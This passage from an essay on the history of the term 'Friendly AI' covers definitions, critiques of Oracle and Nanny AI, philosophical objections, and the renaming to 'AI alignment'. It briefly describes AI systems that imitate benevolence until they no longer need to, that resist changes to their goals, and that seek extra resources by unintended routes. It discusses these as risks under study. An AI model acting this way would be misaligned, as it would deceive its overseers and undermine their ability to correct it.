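| with motivations its makers specified | The *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter | Yes, if they specified them |
| that its makers designed to be of low risk | *Thinking inside the box* | Yes, if they designed it that way |
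| with a stable, desirable utility function | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Only if it has such a function |
| whose goals are an ideal extrapolation of human values | ChrisHallquist, interpreting Muehlhauser and Salamon | Almost certainly not |
| that follows Yudkowsky's particular design | Goertzel | No |

Taken literally, the second definition includes Bostrom's paperclip machine, if its makers deliberately gave it the goal of making paperclips. ChrisHallquist pointed out that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser obviously wanted more than this, since part of the problem they described was choosing the right motivations.

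Another case separates the first definition from the fifth. Commenters recalled Yudkowsky's story about a failed utopia, in which a machine improves the world but leaves out something people value, perhaps their attachment to their existing partners. Yudkowsky had said he would probably press a button that instantly swapped the real world for the one in the story, because people are dying now. The machine might then count as beneficial on the whole, but it does not implement an ideal extrapolation of human values. A commenter called Giles doubted that it should be called "Friendly".

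The fourth definition depends on the idea of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. A system that uses one picks the action with the highest expected number. ChrisHallquist thought the definition usefully restricted "Friendly AI" to machines with such a function. The commenter timtyler replied that it restricted nothing, because anyone can describe the behaviour of any computable agent as maximising some utility function.

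Another commenter, Manfred, offered the counterexample of a machine that always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. No fixed scores for the states can explain this, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C. Timtyler answered that the scores could depend on the machine's current state. When it is in A, B scores 1 and the others score 0. When it is in B, C scores 1, and so on.

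This reproduces the machine's behaviour only by restating it as numbers. An inspector who had to watch the machine before filling in the scores could not use them to predict whether it would stay safe. The definition is probably useful only if the machine itself uses the utility function to make choices, and timtyler's point does not apply in that case.

Muehlhauser answered the original question with an example in which Friendly AI would be incoherent: an AI can benefit humanity only through something like extrapolated volition, and nobody can ever make sense of extrapolating and combining human values. But this shows only that one method may make no sense. It counts against beneficial AI in general only if there is no other method, which he assumed in the example.

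Another commenter, John_Maxwell, did what the post had asked and replaced the phrase with separate questions. Will creating a given AI have good consequences? To what extent does it have a utility function? How should people define humanity's utility function? How closely does the AI's function match that definition, and will that function stay the same? Two people who disagree about "Friendly AI" could use this list to find which question they differ on.

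### Oracles and nannies

*Thinking inside the box* defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". ChrisHallquist quoted an argument from the paper that anyone who could design a friendly Oracle AI could most likely design a friendly AI without that restriction, so the Oracle would be unnecessary.

The argument fails if "friendly" means "of low risk", as the paper had defined it. The Oracle might be of low risk because it sits in a sealed room and can only print "yes" or "no". The engineers who built it would then know how to seal a room, but not how to make a machine that is safe outside one.

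The Oracle might instead be friendly because of its utility function, so that it could leave the room but its goals give it no reason to. Engineers who can give a machine a lasting goal of this kind might well be able to give a suitable goal to a machine that acts freely. ChrisHallquist thought the argument made sense on this reading. It may still be too optimistic, because "answer questions and stay where you are" could be much easier to specify than everything people care about.

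Armstrong replied that he and his co-authors did mean an AI with a utility function. He had written "low risk" because he thought the challenge was to build a superintelligence that people could survive, and "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that". Yudkowsky had ranked choosing something nice as harder than keeping a goal stable. Because both wrote "Friendly AI", a reader could easily miss that they disagreed about how hard that part of the problem was.

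Goertzel's "Nanny AI" would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. Its job would be to guard them against disaster and delay the singularity until they understood it better. The following argument against building one looks reasonable:

1. Nobody should build a powerful AI that isn't Friendly.
2. A Nanny AI isn't a Friendly AI.
3. So nobody should build a Nanny AI.

If "Friendly" means "of low risk", most people would accept the first line, but the second is false of a Nanny AI that does its job safely. If it means "with goals that are an ideal extrapolation of human values", the second line is true, because a nanny has a much narrower job, but the first needs a defence, since a machine with narrow goals might do no harm. The argument is therefore persuasive only if the reader changes definitions between the two lines.

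ChrisHallquist worried that moving between a broad and a narrow definition of Friendly AI might "end up taking the place of an argument" for the narrow approach. The paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed to treat Oracle and Nanny AIs as alternatives to Friendly AI, although either could have a stable, desirable utility function. The commenter shokwave read the paper more charitably, taking it to mean only that an AI could be an oracle or a nanny without being Friendly, so building one of those was not enough.

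Muehlhauser's defence was that Nanny AI might be "FAI-complete", meaning that building it might require solving every problem involved in building a full Friendly AI. He concluded that it was a Friendly AI. ChrisHallquist answered that this didn't follow, because a team able to build a Nanny AI might also be able to build a Friendly AI and still have good reasons to build the nanny, such as wanting people to make most decisions themselves.

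Reference works did not settle what the phrase meant. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* calls an oracle AI "a regularly proposed solution to the problem of developing Friendly AI", but an archived version of Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* reports Goertzel's suggestion that people might build an AI Nanny instead of a friendly AI.

Clear definitions would not have removed every objection to Oracles, since some doubts about the machine remain whether or not anyone calls it Friendly. In the blog post *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky agreed that a machine that only answers questions "sounds pretty safe", but warned that a superintelligence will look for ways to reach its goals that its makers did not intend. An Oracle built to answer correctly could benefit from more computers, just like the machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

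### What Goertzel thought was impossible

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI of his own, criticised Friendly AI for at least ten years. In 2002 he criticised Yudkowsky's design, which put a specific value, being good to humans, at the top. Goertzel believed that minds naturally put their most abstract values at the top and derive specific ones from them. For example, an AI might derive both "value human life" and "value cows" from "value life". He expected an AI that kept rewriting itself to overturn Yudkowsky's arrangement before long.

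Goertzel acknowledged that his theory of mind was only a hypothesis, and that nobody had the science to calculate the odds. He thought a drastic change of goals was extremely likely, and believed that Yudkowsky considered it unlikely. His objection applies to the sixth definition, and to the word "stable" in the fourth. It doesn't imply that a different design would fail to benefit people, and Goertzel said that he and Yudkowsky had roughly the same aim.

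Goertzel went further in a 2006 essay, which Sotala quoted in the LessWrong discussion. He now defined Friendly AI broadly, as powerful AI that is "beneficent rather than malevolent or indifferent to humans", and judged it "very likely to be unachievable for basic conceptual reasons". Together, these statements imply that any powerful AI will probably be malevolent or indifferent. That would be a strange belief for someone who was trying to build such an AI and who recommended guiding an AI's development by abstract aims such as compassion, growth and choice.

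He was most likely rejecting a guarantee. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) make this explicit in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, where they think that "provably, or otherwise guarantee-ably, Friendly AI is not achievable", but hope to build systems that are "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". They use the term this way while complaining that nobody has said precisely what it means.

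They give three reasons for doubting that anyone could prove an AI Friendly. The proof would probably require great advances in several branches of mathematics. Someone would have to state the goal of Friendliness formally, and philosophers have long struggled to do this for human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of them, but physics has no complete and consistent theory. Goertzel made a similar point in remarks quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He called Friendliness "rather nebulous and difficult to pin down", and expected any general AI to be somewhat unpredictable.

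These objections are strong against anyone who promises a proof, but much weaker against the 2001 definition, which requires only that the AI's actions benefit people. An aircraft can be safe enough to fly in without proof that it will never crash. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence may give its makers only one chance, so they need far more assurance than an airline does. Calling Friendly AI "unachievable" obscures the fact that this is a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

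Other people who called Friendly AI impossible meant instead that the machine would not have good motives at all. Goertzel and Pitt mention the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who thought a mind far more intelligent than ours would almost certainly not care about us, just as people seldom care about much simpler creatures.

According to Goertzel and Pitt, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that Friendly AI is essentially inevitable, because greater intelligence leads to greater cooperation. Yet in a 2011 paper that Sotala quoted, Waser compared "Friendly AI" to insanity and offered a "simpler, safer, and wiser" alternative. He was probably attacking Yudkowsky's plan rather than changing his mind, because he complained in the later paper that Friendly AI depends on calculating humanity's extrapolated volition by some undiscovered method. If so, he could consistently believe that machines would be good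 to people and that "Friendly AI" was a terrible idea.

Goertzel had trouble with names as well. In 2010, he proposed "Coherent Aggregated Volition" as an alternative to Yudkowsky's theory. If Bob often longs to kill all Martians but hopes to become nonviolent, Yudkowsky's method would discard the wish to kill because of that hope, while Goertzel's would discard it because few other people share it and it fits badly with humanity's other values. The two methods could give different results for a cruel wish that most people had and regretted. Readers took "aggregated" to mean that Goertzel wanted to average everyone's views, so he changed the word to "blended".

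### Agreement before understanding

The commenter PhilGoetz thought ChrisHallquist was naive to treat the confusion as an accident, and wrote that the term's purpose was to get people "to agree that it's a good thing before they know what it means". Few people would say they opposed friendly AI, so somebody who hears the phrase may support the project before learning whether it involves low risk, extrapolated volition or a particular design. Leitl had made a similar accusation in 2000.

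A commenter called fubarobfusco replied that this is unavoidable when people talk about a program nobody has written yet. A complete description of quicksort, a well-known method of sorting a list, would amount to the program itself. Likewise, anyone who knew in full detail what a Friendly AI was would already have its code. Until then, people can only say what they would like it to do.

PhilGoetz objected that "Friendly AI" corresponds to the sorted list that people want, not to quicksort, which is just one way of getting it. Otherwise Yudkowsky could not meaningfully say that he wanted to find out how to build a Friendly AI, because he would either know already or not know what he was looking for. Fubarobfusco answered that a person can know part of what he wants from a program without knowing how to write it, or whether it can exist. People once wanted a general method for telling whether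 any given program would eventually stop. They knew exactly what it should do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

The reply shows that it is sensible to want a Friendly AI without knowing how to build one. But people who wanted one had no clear test for it, whereas anybody can check whether a list is in order, and a program that stops has an exact definition. Another commenter suggested that people would recognise a Friendly AI when they saw it, and David_Gerard doubted even that. ChrisHallquist wondered whether the phrase just meant "that thing Eliezer keeps talking about".

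PhilGoetz offered no evidence that anyone had chosen the name to stop people thinking. In 2004 Yudkowsky published 30-odd pages on what he wanted a Friendly AI to do, including the possibility that it might let a selfish majority exclude everyone else. He would probably have left that out if he had been relying on a pleasant word to win agreement. His complaint that the theory was "less vague" and his charging people to argue about it are therefore weaker evidence of such a motive than they might seem.

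## Critics who asked what kind of friend such a machine could be

Some critics took the word "friendly" more literally than Yudkowsky had intended and asked whether a superintelligence could be anyone's friend. Several concluded that it would be a master or a slave instead. Bostrom had partly prompted the question in 2003 by comparing a friendly superintelligence to a true friend.

### From "friendly" to "friend"

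Bostrom argued that a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness won't deliberately abandon that goal. He pointed out that a "friend" who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because a true friend wants to go on caring about you. He then made the same argument without mentioning friends, much as in the Gandhi example: a machine whose goal is X has a reason not to change its goal to Y if that would make X less likely.

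Suppose a machine's top goal is to cure patients, and it cures 1,000 a year. An engineer offers to change that goal to earning money. The machine judges the offer by its present goal and declines, because it predicts that it would then cure only the 600 who can pay. But Bostrom said only that such changes are "generally" irrational. If a blackmailer will destroy the hospital unless the machine accepts the change, and the machine can't stop him, it should accept, because 600 cures are better than none.

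A commenter in an online discussion objected that Bostrom had slipped from "friendly", which means kind and not hostile, to "friend", which means someone attached to another person by affection. Bostrom's comparison works only if a true friend wants to go on caring and a friendly superintelligence is a true friend. The commenter rejected the second premise because people are loyal to friends they happen to have known for some time and exchanged favours with, and it is hard to see how a computer could have that relationship with a whole species.

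This is a good objection to the word, but it does not affect the argument about X and Y. Human friends are also a poor illustration of a machine that reliably protects its goal. Bostrom acknowledged that his reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing desires and may have no top goal. Human friends do sometimes drift apart, even after choices they knew would have that effect.

### Whether a friend needs longings

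In 2011, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman denied that an AI unlike people could be a friend in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only a being with longings of its own can comprehend human longings.
2. A being that can't comprehend human longings can't sympathise with people, so it can't be their friend.
3. An AI, however rational, would not have longings like ours.
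4. So an AI can't be our friend.

To support the third line, they quoted the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, because needs begin with an organism's effort to keep itself alive. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, makes a similar complaint about building a "friendly AI" that doesn't know what "friend" means. The post's author thinks that people and the machine won't be able to understand each other if there is no *philia*, the Greek word for friendship, between them.

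Yudkowsky could accept the conclusion, which concerns only the word, since he had said in 2001 that AI friends and drinking companions could come later. But the first premise would matter whatever the machine was called, because a machine that can't understand what people long for may serve them badly. Keiper and Schulman doubted that a machine could ever understand why people wanted liberty, even if it granted it to them.

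Whether a machine could comprehend a human craving depends on what "comprehend" means. A doctor who has never wanted a cigarette can learn when a smoker will crave one and what will help. If that counts as comprehension, a machine might learn it too. If comprehension requires having felt something similar, it is more plausible that a machine would lack it, but the doctor can help the smoker without that experience.

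In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Prinzing agrees with these critics that the problem is about a relationship, but thinks it can be solved. He would give an AI the final goal of loving humanity, and expects its understanding of love to deepen as it becomes more intelligent. He means the love found between close friends and relatives, together with the selfless kind that responds to people in distress, rather than romantic love or attachment to one particular person. He cites psychological studies in which people found it very contradictory to say that someone loved another person without caring about that person's well-being for its own sake.

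Such a machine would not do whatever its loved ones asked. If Abe wants to see Bea destitute, a machine that loves them equally won't help him. If each demands that it side against the other, Prinzing suspects the most loving response would be to withdraw from both and hope they make peace.

Prinzing's proposal resembles Hibbard's plan for machines that love everyone, but Prinzing wants the machine to learn what love is rather than count signs of happiness. He assumes that somebody has already worked out how to teach an AI such concepts and express them in code, so he sets aside much of what Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about. He also admits that a loving machine needs sensible beliefs about what is good for people. A religious zealot, for example, may sincerely love his neighbour and still convert him by force. Prinzing expects a superintelligence to know better, and argues that it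 would respect people's autonomy because autonomy is part of their well-being.

### Machines that imitate friendship

In 2020, two philosophers used "friendly AI" in a much more modest sense, for the talking assistants and companions of the near future. They thought these machines could not be real friends, because friendship has to go both ways, but proposed that designers make them imitate enough features of friendship to count as friendly.

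One of their examples was CIMON, a robot that kept an astronaut company on the International Space Station in 2018. When he told it to stop playing his favourite song, it carried on and accused him of being mean. But they worried more about machines that always obey. They argued that people develop good character by practising, and that giving orders to an obedient machine all day is practice in treating others as slaves. That habit may then carry over to how they treat people. It would therefore be better for machines to behave somewhat like friends, who sometimes object.

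These critics took their account of friendship from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships based on admiration for the other's character, on pleasure and on advantage. A machine has no character to admire, but it can imitate some features of a pleasant or useful friend. It might suggest taking the bus on a rainy morning when a commuter would rather drive. It might also notice that its owner keeps lying on social media, explain why this is wrong and help him practise telling the truth.

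Another philosopher replied the following year that the effects would depend on the person. An adult with a settled character will probably not become cruel because a machine is obedient, or kind because it is polite. A child's character is still forming, but a child who realises that a machine has no feelings may learn to mistreat even a friendly one. The philosopher also pointed out that people become caring by looking after others, so a society that hands this work to friendly machines gives its members less practice. The example was the automatic doors in Swedish public buildings, which are very useful to people who need them but leave others with fewer chances to hold a door open and perhaps less awareness that anyone needs help.

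The dispute is about testable claims, such as whether people who are rude to machines become ruder to each other, and has little to do with Yudkowsky's claim. Imitating friendship might be enough for a machine of limited power, but in a superintelligence it is close to what Yudkowsky and colleagues feared in 2010, an AI that imitates benevolence until it no longer needs to. A reader who searches for "Friendly AI" could therefore find one paper that recommends imitating friendship and another that treats such imitation as a warning sign.

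### Morality as engineering

Keiper and Schulman's second argument doesn't depend on the meaning of "friend". They argued that nobody can guarantee that a machine will act ethically, because its makers would first have to know which ethical system is best and largely agree on it. Philosophers have argued about this for more than two thousand years, and more computing power won't settle it, because people disagree about how much different outcomes are worth as well as about which outcomes are likely.

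Critics imagined a robot babysitter and a child who asks for ice cream. The child's wish and the absence of immediate pain apparently favour saying yes, but the robot also has information about the risks of sugar and fat, and of too little fat. The child may not have eaten dinner, or may be very sad. If he helps himself without asking, the robot has to decide whether to stop him and how much force to use. In a harder case, an armed robot can stop a man from shooting someone only by shooting him first. Someone dies either way, and the right choice may depend on whether the gunman is a police officer.

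Keiper and Schulman aimed these examples at the volition-based Friendliness of Yudkowsky's 2001 book. They thought its list of rules was almost identical to Asimov's first two laws, except that the robot would want to follow them. They were right that such a list doesn't settle conflicts between its rules, but Yudkowsky had never meant it to be the whole theory. They also accused Friendly AI theorists of ignoring the difficult questions of ethics, though it would have been fairer to say that Yudkowsky hoped to hand many of those questions to the machine.

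In 2003, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for much longer. Its makers wouldn't have to settle moral philosophy first, but they would have to choose a procedure for that longer reflection, and people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about what counts as thinking well.

As with Goertzel's objections, much depends on the word "guarantee". A teenage babysitter hasn't solved ethics either, but can phone the parents to ask whether the children may have ice cream. A robot could do the same, unless it was too powerful for anyone to correct.

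A writer for the Foresight Institute described people working on Friendly AI as trying to redo moral philosophy from scratch "and get it right this time". The writer thought this was worthwhile, but that it was silly to expect anyone to solve the whole subject in a useful sense.

### The ancient Greeks and the trouble with "would"

Muehlhauser and Bostrom agreed that it would be a mistake to build today's morality permanently into a machine. They suggested that if the ancient Greeks had built superintelligent machines and given them Greek values as a final goal, the machines might have preserved slavery for ever. People today presumably have moral failings too, so a Friendly AI must leave room for moral progress. Muehlhauser and Bostrom mentioned one possible way to do this, a procedure much like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

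Boyles and Joaquin (2020), in *Why friendly AIs won’t be that friendly*, replied that machines of this kind would not turn out to be very friendly. They raised three difficulties about statements of the form "If people were like this, they would value that":

1. There are infinitely many "ifs" for programmers to put into the machine.
2. It is hard to say which values are better than the ones people have now.
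3. Even a complete description of the improved people doesn't seem to imply anything about which values are ideal.

The title plays on the word "friendly", but all three difficulties concern the claim, and renaming the project would not remove them.

The difficulty about infinitely many "ifs" is probably the easiest to answer. Someone can work out that his sister would have taken an umbrella if it had rained from what he knows about her and about umbrellas, without memorising a list of every possible kind of weather. A machine that can learn could presumably do the same, so programmers wouldn't need to enter each condition separately.

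The third difficulty is more fundamental, because predicting what someone would come to value doesn't show that it is right. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that a slave-owner in ancient Athens would have condemned slavery after a year as a slave. That is a fact about his psychology, not proof that slavery is wrong, and another Athenian might have come out of the same year wanting more slaves. Defenders can answer that the machine only has to predict what people would come to value, not deduce what is right. But they must then explain why the machine should follow those predictions, and in particular why a year of slavery improves a man's judgement while a year of propaganda corrupts it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom said only that the approach "may be a productive solution", and did not claim to have answered this.

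### A kind master

In 1970, Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine that once computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and might be kept as pets if they were lucky. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, later said that people wanted to be the family pet. The philosopher Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people should not want to be pets, even if their owner is certain to be kind.

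Sparrow relies on the work of Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis. It need not ever do so. A horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which can be shortened as follows:

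1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must not be under anyone's domination.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow considers several ways to avoid this problem. A machine that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It might instead ask people what they wanted and do only that. A democratic government does something similar, but its citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, whereas people could not overthrow a superintelligence.

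Sparrow's hardest case is a machine that is certain never to want to harm people. He admits that this case strains ordinary ideas of freedom, but argues that people would still be in the machine's power because it could harm them if it wanted to. If engineers somehow made it incapable of wanting to, he doubts that it would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also increase the danger that its idea of people's interests would diverge from their own, with no way to correct it.

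This argument is entirely about the claim, because Sparrow would object even to a machine as friendly as his opponents could want. He mentions "value alignment" as another name for the same problem, and his objection applies equally under that name. It would also outlast the halt to AI development that MIRI wants, because it would still apply after someone had found out how to make a superintelligence safe.

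Luck replies by putting God in the machine's place. God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow God, and perfect goodness would not remove that power. If Sparrow is right, people should not want God to exist either. Anyone who would be glad if God existed must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first. He thinks people should want as much freedom as possible without ruling out interference that is morally right.

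Luck gives the example of a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, while one that could act against them would step in. Luck thinks the future with intervention is plainly better, although people in it are less free. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

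The example shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing worth having. It doesn't show that people should give it up in practice, because Luck stipulates that his machine interferes only when it is right to, and he says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be like that. The comparison with God also leaves out that people have to decide whether to build a superintelligence. They face no such decision about God, and this difference matters to Sparrow's practical conclusion.

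Bostrom thought in 2003 that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later. On that assumption, the choice is between a kind master and an unkind one, and Friendly AI is still worth pursuing. Sparrow rejects the assumption and compares AI to chemical and biological weapons, which governments have banned. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can stop the research.

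Luck's paper gives the phrase another meaning. He calls an AI "aligned" if all its goals appropriately match people's own, and "friendly" if it is only generally well disposed to them. A friendly AI in his sense is a second-best result, whereas Yudkowsky used the phrase for the whole aim.

### A willing slave

One online commenter greatly disliked the name "friendly AI" and thought "slave AI" would be more accurate. The commenter argued that friendship benefits both sides, whereas people would design this machine to serve their needs without any thought of serving its needs.

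In his 2003 paper, Bostrom had observed that humans are "rarely willing slaves", but he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose supergoal was to serve humanity and which had no wish to free itself. Defenders in the online discussion similarly replied that "slave" suggests a being forced to act against its will, and that nobody calls a lawnmower a slave.

The critic then asked whether a kidnapper who lobotomises his prisoner so that she no longer tries to escape has become her friend. A defender answered that changing someone's values is different from creating someone with values, since any mind must have some. The critic replied with the example of a man who uses genetic engineering to produce a woman who is desperate to please him. He hasn't changed anyone's values, and she may be perfectly content, but most people would still think he had done something terrible.

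That example is powerful because the woman is a person. If a Friendly AI has no experiences and nothing can be good or bad for it, it is closer to the lawnmower, and there is nobody to enslave. If it has experiences, its contentment may not be enough to excuse its makers. In either case, it is fair to complain that "friend" is the wrong word. The more serious complaint, that building such a machine would wrong it, depends on whether anything can be good or bad for it. Someone could make that complaint while accepting everything Yudkowsky said about the danger.

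Critics have seen the same machine as a master or a slave because they were thinking about different things. Sparrow, who sees a master, is thinking about power, and a superintelligence would have far more of it than people. Those who call it a slave are thinking about its purposes, which people would have chosen to suit themselves. Parents of a newborn are in a somewhat similar position, since they get up at night when the baby cries and also decide everything that happens to it, although the baby didn't design them. Friends are roughly equal in power, and neither has chosen what the other will care about, so "friend" fits such a machine badly on both counts.

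Keiper and Schulman argued in 2011 that people want such machines "because we want both rulers and slaves". They offered no evidence for this psychological explanation, and it isn't needed. Anyone who tries to build something much more powerful than people and devoted to their good will produce both a ruler and a slave, whatever their motives. A companion piece in The New Atlantis similarly argues that the robots' rebellion in Čapek's play *R.U.R.* only makes obvious a hierarchy that would have existed even if the robots had worked as their makers hoped.

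The roboticist Hans Moravec preferred to compare future machines to children. He expected robotic corporations to overrun humanity and take its resources, but suggested that people might find this more attractive if they thought of the robots as their "mind children". Muehlhauser and Bostrom remarked that not everyone's idea of a happy family involves the children killing and eating their parents. They added that even people willing to sacrifice themselves for such descendants would have to work hard to make sure the descendants did something worthwhile, rather than calculate the digits of pi forever.

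## The change of name from "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

Muehlhauser (2014), then the head of MIRI, wanted a better name for what his institute studied. In *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, he acknowledged that "Friendly AI" was the most established term, but feared it might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the polite robot from *Star Wars*. He also thought it sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program".

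Anyone who hears "Friendly AI" and imagines C-3PO has misunderstood the phrase. Someone who finds it whimsical may dismiss it, or may understand the claim but not want colleagues to hear them discussing it. Muehlhauser considered six other names and found a problem with each.

| Name | What he liked | What worried him |
|---|---|---|
| safe AGI | It is easy to interpret, and governments like to say they are paying for safety | Researchers may reply that a safe AGI is impossible |
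| AGI safety | The same advantages | A friend thought AI researchers might feel accused of doing unsafe work, though Muehlhauser had never heard one say so |
| high-assurance AGI | Engineers already use "high assurance" for systems such as autopilots and Mars rovers | Nobody will believe that an AGI could be as predictable as the software that controls trains |
| AGI control | It suggests containing the machine, which sounds feasible | It may sound like slavery to people who think robots could have rights |
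| ethical AGI | Nothing | It sounds like philosophy, seems to assume objective moral facts, and implies that most of the work is in choosing the goal |
| beneficial AGI | It is better than "ethical" | It sounds like cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics |

Most of Muehlhauser's worries concerned unwanted associations, but with "safe AGI" he worried that a researcher might understand the phrase and still doubt that it was possible. He imagined the researcher answering that no system could be smarter than people, free to act in the world and also safe, so the whole programme was "a pipe dream". Muehlhauser replied that many things once looked impossible, and that nobody could get the whole world to promise never to build AGI, so it made sense to spend a few decades trying to make it safe. He admitted that this was probably not very reassuring.

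Some readers thought Muehlhauser should welcome the reaction. One wrote that if people say safety is impossible, half the work is done, and the other half is convincing them that somebody has to attempt it anyway. This is a good point about communication, but Muehlhauser also wanted to recruit these people, and few researchers devote their careers to a problem they consider hopeless.

He ended by calling "AGI safety" his least-disliked term and wishing for better options. "Alignment" was not among his candidates.

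### What readers said about "friendly" and "safe"

The strongest complaint about the old name came from a reader who discussed the risks of AGI with parts of the British government, apparently the philosopher Toby Ord (Muehlhauser's reply calls him Toby). He wrote that the phrase had become "something of an albatross around our necks", and that he could never use it with officials without seriously undermining his own points. He had a practical reason to care how the phrase sounded. But because he avoided it, he was predicting how officials would react, and they might have been more tolerant than he expected.

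Another reader had seen people misread the phrase as meaning an AI that is your friend or one that obeys orders. Somebody else found a 2009 email discussion in which people had already suggested "benevolent AI", "humane AI" and "moral AI". The institute had used the last two terms in its 2004 press release about *I, Robot*, so dissatisfaction with the name was probably older than Muehlhauser's post.

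A long comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, defended "Friendly AI", or at least attacked the alternatives. Muehlhauser replied that he didn't blame the commenter for picking the phrase, but added "or was it Bostrom?"

The defender first objected that "safe AI" gives the wrong idea of the work. It suggests that AIs are dangerous for some mysterious reason, and that engineers can make an ordinary one, such as a paperclip machine, safe by adding a conscience module. He thought that nearly all self-improving machines would be indifferent to people, so their makers would have to design the right goals in from the start.

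He also thought "safe" was a code word. Most of MIRI's supporters were technology enthusiasts who had watched campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified food demand ever more safety until hardly anyone could use either. If MIRI spoke of "safe AI", these supporters would expect it to demand unlimited spending on tiny risks. He compared the name to a campaign for "safe nuclear power plants", which would annoy the industry by implying that existing plants were unsafe and still not satisfy opponents of nuclear power.

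He wrote that the phrase "Friendly AI" was "there to just not sound like anything, more or less". He suggested that a replacement might do the same, perhaps by using Greek or Latin roots. Another commenter proposed "Certus-AI", from a Latin word for "dependable", but the name resembled "certifiable".

If the aim was a phrase with no associations, "friendly" was an odd choice. Children learn the word early, and members of the Extropians list were using it in its everyday sense just before Yudkowsky capitalised it. A commenter told the defender that "Friendly AI" now sounded like a companion robot. The stated aim may therefore be a justification he thought of later, or he may have meant only that the phrase didn't bring any political campaign to mind.

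Muehlhauser replied that most of these objections applied to "safe AGI" and not to "AGI safety". The defender had said that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, would never support anything called "safe computing", but Muehlhauser pointed out that Schneier happily works in a field called "computer security". That name implies only some degree of protection, and nobody in the field finds it offensive. Muehlhauser accepted that "AGI safety" might make people think of patches and modules. But he said "Friendly AI" was "a non-starter" for many clever or influential people, and he preferred a slightly misleading name that kept people listening long enough to hear the correction.

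The defender was thinking about donors who loved technology, while Muehlhauser was thinking about the brilliant researchers MIRI was struggling to attract. He thought a "whimsical home-brewed term" put researchers off, especially when they also noticed MIRI's arrogant tone and its apparent ignorance of related work. It is hard to know how much harm the name did, because a professor who read one of MIRI's papers and did not write back might have disliked any of the three.

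A poll in the comments produced a clear favourite, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that even LessWrong's readers thought there were better names than "Friendly AI". One reader observed that voters were probably choosing the name they thought would work best on outsiders.

### How "alignment" arrived

According to Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, the new name came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Bensinger recalled that in 2014 Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace the name "the Friendly AI problem". Neither liked "the control problem", the name in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, and both began to use it. MIRI's first public document to reflect the change was its research agenda of December 2014.

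Russell (2014) had already presented the idea on 14 November in *Of myths and moonshine*, on the website Edge. He argued that the main danger was a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal. He warned that the machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", in a passage that FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, quoted as an account of its own position. The dates fit Bensinger's story, but they would fit equally well if someone at MIRI had simply read the essay. Russell may not have been the first to use the term, since Shapiro and Shachter had published a conference paper on "value alignment" in 2002.

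Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that he liked the word "alignment" because it suggested pointing an AI in a particular direction, as engineers must point a rocket after building it. To him, "control problem" sounded as if the rocket already pointed the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He had long made the same complaint about films in which people restrain a rebellious machine. He also disliked "AI safety", because it made safety sound like a separate subject from building AI. Nobody studies "bridge safety" apart from how to build bridges, since a bridge that falls down is badly built.

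Others had criticised both older names while Bostrom was writing his book. One participant in an online discussion said that "Friendliness just sounds silly". Another feared that "control" would remind people of aircraft flight control and lead them to think that enough money and engineers could solve the problem.

The new name spread slowly. In January 2015, Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. In *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays on Edge, Yudkowsky called the most important issue the "value loading problem", another of Bostrom's terms. That April, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reported to a wider public that Russell wanted machines to "remain aligned with human values". The name became common among researchers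 around 2018, when a newsletter and then the Alignment Forum adopted it, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought it to general readers in 2020. By then Russell had switched to "provably beneficial AI", and the subtitle of his 2019 book used "the problem of control".

Some people valued the change as marketing. *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a LessWrong discussion of Russell's essay, opens with a reader's example of a company whose share-trading program rewrites itself until nobody recognises it. The company would want proof that the program's goal was still to make money. It would have little interest in an institute concerned with "the friendliness of AI", but might well pay one that could keep a program's goals fixed through every change, even if both institutes did the same research.

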